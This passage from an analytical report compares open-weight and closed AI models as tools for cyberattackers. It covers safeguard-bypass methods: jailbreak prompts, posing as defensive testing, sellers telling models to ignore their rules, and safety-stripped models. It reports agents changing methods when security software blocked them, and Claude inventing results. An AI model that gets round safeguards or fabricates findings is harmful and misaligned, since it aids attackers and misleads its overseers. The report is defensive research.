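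The closed models' scores therefore show roughly what an attacker would get from a perfect jailbreak, one that gets past every outer protection, doesn't reduce accuracy and never leads to a ban. This estimate is rough because CAISI left each model's own refusal training in place, so a closed model could still decline a task.

The open-weight scores need no similar downward adjustment. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as an attacker could, and the model never refused to develop an exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks either, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. A safety-stripped copy would add almost nothing for this kind of work, because there were no refusals to remove.

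Stripping matters more when a request is openly malicious. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty such requests, on subjects like sabotage and evading defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. An attacker could avoid many of those refusals by presenting the work as an ordinary security task.

The losses that Zhu and colleagues measured in jailbroken Claude models suggest that an imperfect jailbreak could cancel a closed model's lead of several months. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test. Losing 7.7% of that score would bring it down to about 53%, almost level with the 52% that GLM-5.3 scored in Japan. Losing 40% would bring it down to 34%, about level with Kimi K3. This is only an illustration, because the losses come from a different model and different tasks, and the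 two institutes tested under different conditions.

Anthropic reroutes certain Fable 5 requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, but in the Japanese test Opus 4.8 reached the highest level on one task, compared with eight for GLM-5.3. An attacker whose exploit-writing requests were rerouted would therefore have done better with the downloadable GLM-5.3, unless they could get past the rerouting and use Fable 5.

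### Settings and running costs

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by running it badly, a problem known as under-elicitation. In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. Staff checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks.

GLM-5.3's low score was mainly due to the harness settings. The institute changed three of them, which controlled whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was on. The score then rose to 8.34, nearly fourteen times the original figure. Without these changes, the institute would have concluded that the new model was worse than its predecessor. It does not know which of the three changes raised the score.

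The episode makes low scores for open-weight models hard to trust unless someone has examined the runs. AISI says its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance, whereas attackers can change the settings, tools and instructions as much as they like. However, better settings can raise closed models' scores too, and the Japanese institute did not use the revised set-up for its Opus 4.8 figure. The lead it reported for GLM-5.3 may therefore be somewhat too large, although CAISI's higher figure for Opus 4.8, 38.1%, is still well below GLM-5.3's score.

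Letting a model use more tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) can matter as much as better settings. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, newer models would take about ten months to deliver the same gain, which is longer than the whole lag between open-weight and closed models. Closed models also benefit from bigger budgets, so extra spending favours open-weight models only where they are cheaper to run.

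The open-weight models cost less to run than the closed ones in AISI's tests. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual costs may have differed.

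An attacker could therefore buy about 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. That would be good value on tasks V4-Pro can sometimes complete, but the extra runs would be of little use on "The Last Ones" if every run stalled at the same step.

The price per token can also be misleading, because some models use far more tokens than others. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the lowest level of success on a task, more than either of the other models. It was still cheaper than Opus 4.8, at an estimated $3.70 against $7.26. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost about $679 and took 74 hours. These prices are for hosted services, not for running a private copy.

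### Tests closer to a real target

AISI's cyber ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company network, which makes every model look more dangerous. Nobody is watching for intruders, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers have made sure that a route to the goal exists. Kimi K3's one complete run led AISI and CAISI to conclude only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

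The lack of defenders on test ranges could also distort the measured lag. A model can use trial and error without penalty on an undefended range, but on a monitored network each failed attempt could expose it. If open-weight models make more failed attempts than closed ones, they would fall further behind against real defenders. Evaluators would need ranges with active defences to test this.

ExploitBench also leaves out the sandbox that confines a compromised part of a real browser, because it runs V8 by itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) came closer to real conditions by testing GLM-5.3 against complete browsers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model could use that code to write a working exploit in the meantime.

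The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, with the fastest taking 12. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which has since fixed it. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

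The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. An attacker starting from scratch might avoid some of that expense but would probably not get everything right the first time.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about another $100,000. The cheap browser attack that Anthropic built with GLM-5.3-Flash also targeted Chrome, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's test used an already known flaw, while Ament and colleagues' model had to work from recent fixes.

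The experiment by Ament and colleagues shows that an open-weight model can be several months behind closed models and still break into widely used software. It cannot show how far GLM-5.3 trails, because they did not run a closed model for comparison. They caution that the failure against Chrome is weak evidence of safety, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. One candidate for a stronger model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in early November. Early benchmark figures suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

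## What attackers are known to use, and how fear of detection shapes the choice

An attacker who could download GLM-5.3 may still prefer a familiar chatbot or a cheap subscription from a seller on Telegram. Criminal forums and investigations of real attacks give some idea of what attackers choose, but not a reliable count, because someone who runs a model privately and carefully leaves little evidence.

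### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT, one of the first AI products for criminals, appeared in June 2023. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, built it on a small open model called GPT-J, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025). It let customers avoid ChatGPT's restrictions, but GPT-J was a much weaker model. WormGPT closed the same year, after a journalist revealed who had made it.

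Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two of their products, which the security company Cato Networks examined in 2025. One, on sale from February 2025, was a wrapper that used Grok through xAI's own service. The other, on sale from October 2024, used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. In both cases the seller had instructed the model to ignore its usual rules. Cato concluded that criminals were adapting existing models rather than building new ones.

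xAI could look for the added instructions and cut off the seller of the Grok version, although Cato's Vitaly Simonovich warned that this could become a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral has no such power over a private copy of Mixtral. Customers use a Telegram chatbot either way, so they may not know whether an AI developer can read their requests. The seller can probably read them too.

Products of this kind typically cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year. Some sellers also offered a private set-up for €5,000, about nine times the annual price, so they apparently expected a few customers to pay a lot for a system of their own. The Mixtral version had about 7,500 subscribers on Telegram, according to Information Security Buzz, but people can subscribe to a channel without buying anything.

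Sellers' descriptions of their products are unreliable. The sellers of Xanthorox, another criminal product, claimed it was an independent model, but it relied on jailbroken commercial services, according to the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

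### What forum users discuss and sell

For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums and similar sites. More than 77% of the posts were about ways around the restrictions in public models, 22% were about uncensored models and their training, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack.

These percentages measure discussion, which may differ from use. A jailbreak can stop working when a developer updates its defences, so people have to keep asking for new ones. Someone with a working stripped model has less to ask about. Discussion of jailbreaks rose sharply between December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the release of several major models shortly before.

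BI.ZONE also classified about 30% of the uncensored products as public models with preset prompts, and the other 70% as open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious content. This seems to conflict with Cato's finding that both WormGPTs it examined relied on added instructions.

The conflict is mostly superficial. Cato looked at two products, while BI.ZONE surveyed a market about a year later. Cato also presented its two WormGPTs as unusual. CyberScoop reported that criminals usually assemble such products from open-source models and other tools, but these two had simpler origins. The Grok product fits BI.ZONE's smaller group. The Mixtral product is harder to place because it combined an open-weight model with a preset prompt, which neither of BI.ZONE's groups clearly covers.

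A real disagreement would remain if many of the products in BI.ZONE's larger group had only a preset prompt. BI.ZONE does not explain how it told the two groups apart, and the Xanthorox case is a reason not to rely on adverts. The 70% is also a share of products, not customers, so a few popular wrappers could have more users than all the fine-tuned models together.

BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts were well structured but had broken or incomplete parts, and the worst did not run. Code from jailbroken public models also usually failed, although skilled users could combine working fragments. BI.ZONE published these results in June 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, so they probably understate what a private model can now do.

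Some sellers are trying to improve their models. BI.ZONE found forum posts seeking specialists to fine-tune models on malware code and detailed accounts of exploits, and Cato had seen signs of similar recruitment a year earlier. This recruitment suggests that removing refusals isn't enough to make a model good at attacks.

### Attacks through closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) how the group built software around Claude's coding agent and tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing. The model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, moving through networks and sorting stolen data, with people stepping in at only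 a few points.

Claude did a high share of the work, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented results, so the attackers had to check its work.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases include very different kinds of attacker:

- A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents automatically rebuilt malware that security products had detected.
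- Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data for extortion. One took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. In one month, its automated research into network equipment produced more than a dozen possible flaws that nobody had previously reported.
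- A lone French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 political organisations, media outlets and suppliers, and got inside at least 14.

Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support. All the attackers used versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used the stronger Fable or Mythos models, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier might therefore have handled many of the same jobs, if it were as reliable.

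At least one criminal group put a lot of effort into trying to get the best closed model, even though open-weight alternatives were free. The Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

Anthropic reports that it also studied a larger set of less notable cases, 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 observations of such activity. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware or do other work on attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* notes that the study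 covers only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Brief or cautious users are therefore likely to be under-represented.

Other developers have seen similar misuse. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and other governments had used ChatGPT for purposes that included writing malware, according to The Record. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state groups and criminals continued to use commercial models. A Chinese group had used Gemini to speed up work on a tool that probably helped it hide its internet traffic, and one piece of Android malware sent requests to Gemini while running.

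Google's later reports describe attackers handing over more of the work to AI agents. In one campaign, attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource, then plan and carry out a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November, state groups and criminals were increasingly adopting systems of several cooperating agents.

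*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI developers. Cisco's threat researchers, Talos, analysed records of prompts left on attackers' own computers. Most attackers got models to cooperate without any sophisticated technique, across different models and platforms. One model objected to helping with an attack meant to overwhelm a website, but by then the attacker had the finished tool. The study found that skill largely determined the results. Novices produced crude tools they could not improve, while experts produced sophisticated ones.

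### Attacks with open-weight models

Attackers can use an open-weight model through a hosting company instead of running it privately. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Russia-linked group APT28 used malware that sent requests to open models on Hugging Face. The hosting company could in principle have noticed or blocked those requests, so APT28 gained little of the secrecy that a private copy offers.

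In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked organisations in Asia with an agent connected to a DeepSeek model. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and had briefly tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 thought the hacker was comparing products to find a preferred set of tools.

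The agent chose the targets for three exploit attempts, all of which failed because of how the victims had configured their systems. The hacker was more successful working manually, stealing data in one case and running commands on a victim's system in another. The campaign did not fully compromise any intended target. Unit 42 was more concerned about the hacker's steady improvements than about the damage so far.

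In November 2026, the security company Malbear Labs disclosed that an agent running on DeepSeek Flash had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The operator gave brief instructions and checked in occasionally. When security software blocked one approach, the agent changed its method by itself, and it later wrote a replacement for a blocked tool. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, reports that the agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records. Malbear does not say in its post whether it checked that claim with the victims.

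The attacker gave DeepSeek Flash a long jailbreak prompt, and the transcripts contain no refusals. A safety-stripped model would not have needed such a prompt, so the attacker probably left the model unmodified. Neither Malbear nor Unit 42 said whether the model in its case ran privately or through a hosting service, so both cases are evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but not that they host them privately.

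Acronis' *BOSSAI*, also from November 2026, describes the clearest known case of an attacker running safety-stripped models privately. One operator in Taiwan set up twelve AI agents that targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese open-weight models refused the hacking work too, and the operator then turned to safety-stripped models on local hardware.

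The stripped models did not refuse the work but were less effective and short of computing resources. The agents made many mistakes and produced more information than one person could handle. The operator had told them to work without asking for guidance, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. Still, Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data. Attackers can evidently combine a strong model that has safeguards with a weaker one that will do what those safeguards block.

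These results contrast with the steady cooperation that Biasini and colleagues found. Several commercial models asked the Taiwanese operator for proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator provided none. A more persistent attacker might have got further, which could explain the difference.

| Operation | Main model | Where the model ran | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, disclosed in 2025 | Claude | Hosted | A few successful intrusions among about 30 targets |
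| Russian espionage group | Claude | Hosted | Stolen mailboxes and government records |
| Hacker described by Unit 42 | A DeepSeek model | Not stated | Some stolen data, but no full compromise |
| Attack on European telecom | DeepSeek Flash | Not stated | Access to internal systems; larger claims unconfirmed |
| BOSSAI | Stripped models for attacks | Locally | Confirmed breaches and stolen medical data |

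### What investigators can see

Most of the detailed reports about AI-assisted attacks come from companies that host models, and these companies cannot see what attackers do with private copies. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns" of misuse across all frontier models. That may well be true of other hosted models, but the cases provide little evidence about private ones.

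A simple calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let *h* be the share of AI-assisted attackers who use hosted models and *p* the share who use private ones. Investigators identify the model in a fraction *a* of the hosted cases and a fraction *b* of the private ones. Then

hosted share of reports = (*h* × *a*) ÷ (*h* × *a* + *p* × *b*).

Suppose investigators identify the model in 20% of attacks that use hosted models and 2% of attacks that use private ones (both figures are invented). If attackers split evenly between the two, hosted models would account for 91% of the identified cases. If four out of five attackers used private models, hosted ones would still account for 71%. A long list of attacks through Claude and Gemini is therefore consistent with almost any level of private use.

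Evidence from a victim's network rarely solves this problem, because an exploit does not show which model the attacker used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed a criminal had developed with AI. The code had features typical of AI output, such as unusually thorough explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the attacker had used Gemini, but it did not identify the model.

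Investigators learn more when attackers leave their own servers open. Malbear found the telecom attacker's files during a routine search for exposed directories. Another open server belonged to a Chinese-speaking group that Talos calls UAT-10147. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) reports strong signs of AI assistance in 209 of the server's 6,360 files. The files listed, or recorded scans of, more than 650,000 systems, but Talos found much less evidence of successful break-ins. Without the server, investigators might have seen only scattered scans.

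Open-weight models are more prominent in cases that outsiders uncovered. The hacker in Uren's account used Claude and GPT-5.2, but the operators in the Unit 42, Malbear and Acronis cases relied mainly on open-weight models for the attacks. Four cases are far too few for an estimate, and some of these operators may have chosen Chinese models for their price or language. Still, the pattern suggests that reports from Anthropic and Google understate the use of open-weight models.

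Discoveries by outsiders are also biased, because outsiders are more likely to find careless attackers. Biasini and colleagues collected their records from cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so their study would have missed attackers who used only private models. Nobody has a good sample of attackers who both run a model privately and protect their servers.

### What exposure costs an attacker

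Attackers who use a hosted model leave unusually detailed evidence for investigators. Anthropic used its records to link the Chinese-speaking group's separate projects and found that two members were computing undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. In other cases, Anthropic also published aliases and network addresses, banned the accounts involved and shared information with authorities. Attackers can replace a banned account, so losing one is a minor setback compared with leaving evidence they cannot erase, such as a list of targets.

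How much the risk of detection matters depends on the attacker. A criminal in a country that cooperates with foreign police could go to prison, while a government hacker working from their own country has little fear of arrest. But a government hacker still has reason to worry about revealing intelligence targets, so the Russian group's use of an American company's model is surprising. The group may have thought detection unlikely, or decided that Claude was useful enough to justify the risk.

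Other attackers have been needlessly careless. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed an address used for storing stolen material and left passwords for other tools in the open. Attackers this careless probably don't study a model's logging policy closely before choosing it.

Attackers put effort into surviving bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese-linked groups using or trying tools that combine several accounts or automatically register new ones, including getting through checks that a real person is signing up. The same tools let users exploit free trials and share costs, so their popularity is not clear evidence that attackers fear detection. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how some attackers avoid both charges and bans by stealing access to models that other people pay for.

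A ban also disrupts an attacker less if they can resume work quickly. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions. Someone who keeps such records outside the account could load them into a new one. If a group works for three weeks before each ban and needs two days to recover (again, invented figures), it loses about 9% of its time. Bans would be far more disruptive if they came within hours, before an agent had done much useful work.

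Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain, and they could also deter people who worry about arrest, because a verified name makes the logs more incriminating. They would do less against a state group that can supply convincing false identities.

### What privacy costs an attacker

Running a large model privately costs much more than a criminal subscription. Saxe thought eight processors would be enough for GLM-5.2. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,500 for a month of continuous use. The subscriptions that BI.ZONE found cost from $6 to $990 a month, enough to rent the same processors for about 22 minutes to 62 hours.

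A seller charging $990 would need about twelve customers to cover a month's rent on the machines. Sellers who charge less must share the machines among many more customers, use a smaller model or pass requests to someone else's service. Customers who want a capable private model are unlikely to get one at those lower prices.

A small model avoids most of the hardware cost but is much less capable, as an experiment by You and colleagues showed. The operator in Taiwan faced a similar trade-off. Google described an intrusion in which the attacker got into a company's cloud account and tried to obtain more graphics hardware for AI work, according to SecurityBrief US, which suggests that computing power is scarce enough for attackers to steal.

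Renting hardware also creates a record with the hosting company, even if the company never looks at the prompts. Attackers who buy their own processors can avoid this, but they have to pay the full price up front and could lose the equipment in a police raid.

Attackers who download modified models from anonymous sources also risk infecting their own computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned almost 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. The main campaign hid a program that gives its operator remote control of a Windows computer. Five is a tiny fraction of the total, and a download does not always lead to an infection.

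Skill is another barrier. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that attackers' ability to use AI at scale had not caught up with their desire to. Much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found was still poor. An attacker who struggles to get good results from a hosted chatbot gains little by switching to a model they must also maintain.

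A group that runs agents all day can justify all these costs more easily than a casual fraudster who needs a few phishing emails.

### Why attackers change models

In the few cases where investigators know why an attacker switched to an uncensored model, refusals were the reason. The operator in Taiwan switched to safety-stripped models after others refused to help with the attack. Biasini and colleagues watched another attacker abandon a restricted model for an uncensored one, which completed the task. The hacker in the Unit 42 case seemed to be looking for the best tools. None of these cases clearly supports Saxe's suggestion that attackers move to private models to avoid leaving records.

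That isn't strong evidence against Saxe, because investigators are least likely to find the attackers who switch for secrecy and achieve it. Good private alternatives are also recent. GLM-5.2, which Saxe considered the turning point, came out in June 2026, after most of the period covered by Anthropic's September report.

Baker told Axios that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said that an attacker could run it with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Lanham was describing an advantage that attackers could have, while the forum discussion Baker reported was about getting the model to comply.

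Refusals and logging also have different effects on different attackers. A refusal interrupts the work immediately, so even a novice notices it. Attackers can't see the danger from logs until an account is closed or the police arrive, so they may underestimate it until someone they know gets caught. Stronger safeguards on closed models could therefore push more attackers towards private models even if few of them worry about surveillance.

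Police could eventually get better evidence about private use by seizing attackers' computers. A model's developer can't see requests made to a privately run copy, but the software running it may save them on the attacker's machine.

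## Whether model access turns into successful attacks by people

Most scores that researchers use to compare models come from tests without a human attacker. A real attacker has to choose a target, notice the model's mistakes and decide whether to keep going. A model that does well in tests may therefore help some attackers a lot and others hardly at all.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that ended in a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half of the participants could use AI.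 The participants included novices and technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity, but the study was not about expert hackers.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. If 20% of novices had finished the chain without AI (an invented figure), 38% would have finished with it, compared with about 24% if the increase had been 18% in relative terms.

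RAND describes its estimates for completing whole chains as generally not statistically significant, which the trial's small size helps explain. With about 78 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 16 points. If half the participants were novices, their margin of error would be up to 22 points, and the 18-point gain would be compatible with anything from no effect to a 40-point gain.

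Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so these results can't show whether the models helped a little. They show only that the models didn't make those attacks easy.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

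Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. A safety-stripped model would have spared them the delay, but we can't tell from the trial how many more would have succeeded.

### Agents solved the same challenges months later

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time RAND published the results in May 2026, newer models had surpassed the ones tested.

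In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot to help. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

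Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but no novices took part in the follow-up. The model and the harness also changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, so a downloadable model could probably solve at least some of RAND's challenges too.

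Closed models have since moved further ahead. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace continued from August 2025 to December 2026, the length would have grown about tenfold.

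A biology trial has become dated in a similar way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks that modelled work with viruses. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models made fewer such mistakes. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and a trial with current models might turn out differently.

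### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared people using a safety-stripped or specialised model with people using a jailbroken frontier model. RAND's trial comes closest, but it compared people who had access to commercial models with people who had no AI.

Timing is probably one reason. Open-weight models that could work for long periods as agents arrived only in mid-2026, and RAND's trial took more than eight months from its first session to publication. Jailbreaking is also hard to study because a developer that hasn't agreed to take part may block a method halfway through a trial or ban the researchers' accounts. Researchers would also have to justify giving novices a model that will carry out attacks.

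Cost is another obstacle. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 40%. Each group alone would be more than twice the size of RAND's whole trial.

A useful design would have six groups, all using the same agent software wherever they had a model:

| Group | Tools | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
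| No AI | Web search and standard security software | What people can already do |
| Public frontier model | Normal safeguards, which participants may try to bypass | The help an attacker would really get |
| Unrestricted frontier model | The same model, with the developer's safeguards off | The most that any jailbreak could give |
| Ordinary open-weight model | Refusals intact | What is freely available without modification |
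| Stripped open-weight model | The same model without refusals | The effect of removing refusals |
| Narrow model | A small security specialist without refusals | Whether training makes up for size |

The researchers would assign people at random within each skill level, so that one group didn't get most of the experts by chance. They could recruit fewer people by testing each one more than once. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, has some participants work without a model on the first day and with one on the second. In a hacking trial, people would need a different challenge each time, with the challenges in random order, because they would learn from the first attempt.

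Before the trial starts, the researchers should specify the main outcome as the share of people who complete a whole attack. They should also record the furthest step each person reaches, the time and money spent, and how often refusals or bans stop the work. They should count people who give up or lose their accounts as failures, because leaving them out would make the public frontier model look more useful to attackers than it is.

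The targets should be invented companies on isolated networks, with newly written challenges that no model can have memorised. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond. The researchers could run every downloadable model on their own machines so that nobody could take a copy away.

One reason to use a private model is secrecy. Even this trial would reveal little about how much real attackers value it, because volunteers in a laboratory don't have to fear the police.

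### Adoption and impact as well as ability

Even if a trial shows that people succeed more often with a model, attackers may have no use for it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk depends on whether a model has a capability, how often attackers adopt it, and how much harm follows.

Attackers have more reason to adopt an AI tool if it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, is easy to use, or gives them a better chance of evading defences. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

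Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing to warn against judging risk by a model's ability alone. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023. Another group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. Writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption of the models could also explain the figures.

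Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions that an attacker might realistically ask. The models answered at least 90% of them, but only 33% to 55% of their answers were correct. They rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques but attackers still needed technical knowledge to use it.

That rating dates from when most people used chatbots. The paper warned that adoption could spread if attackers no longer needed great skill to build agents, and Claude Code has since made much of that skill unnecessary. It also said that a highly accurate open-weight model without safety training might help novices more than expected.

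The four adoption factors point in different directions for a stripped model. Attackers can use it against many targets without being banned, and it complies without a jailbreak. But a large one is expensive and difficult to run, and removing refusals doesn't help hide an intrusion from the victim. The framework doesn't weight these factors, so two people could apply it to the same model and reach different conclusions.

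### Novices and experts

A novice depends on the model for nearly everything, while an expert may need it only for the hardest parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has ten steps. The novice needs help with all ten, while the expert needs help with three and could manage each of those alone half the time. A weak model that complies with requests gives correct help on 80% of steps. A strong model that sometimes refuses answers 70% of the novice's requests and 90% of the expert's, and is right 95% of the time when it answers.

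| Attacker | No model | Weak, willing model | Strong, reluctant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Expert | 13% | 51% | 63% |

The novice does better with the weak model, and the expert does better with the strong one. Either attacker should prefer the strong model once it answers more than about 84% of requests, because 0.84 × 95% is roughly 80%. The expert gains more percentage points from either model, although the novice goes from having no chance of success to having some.

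The assumption that models refuse experts less often has some support. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's tests, the three models answered 8% to 34% of blunt requests for help with hacking, compared with at least 90% of neutrally worded technical questions. Someone who knows exactly what to ask can ask it without mentioning an attack, though novices can learn to do this too.

Current restrictions may also limit novices more than experts. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) found in October that every US frontier provider it tested used refusals, screening or special authorisation to restrict models from carrying out attacks by themselves. Some of those models may still help to find vulnerabilities. An expert can exploit these without the model, but a novice needs the model to carry out the attack.

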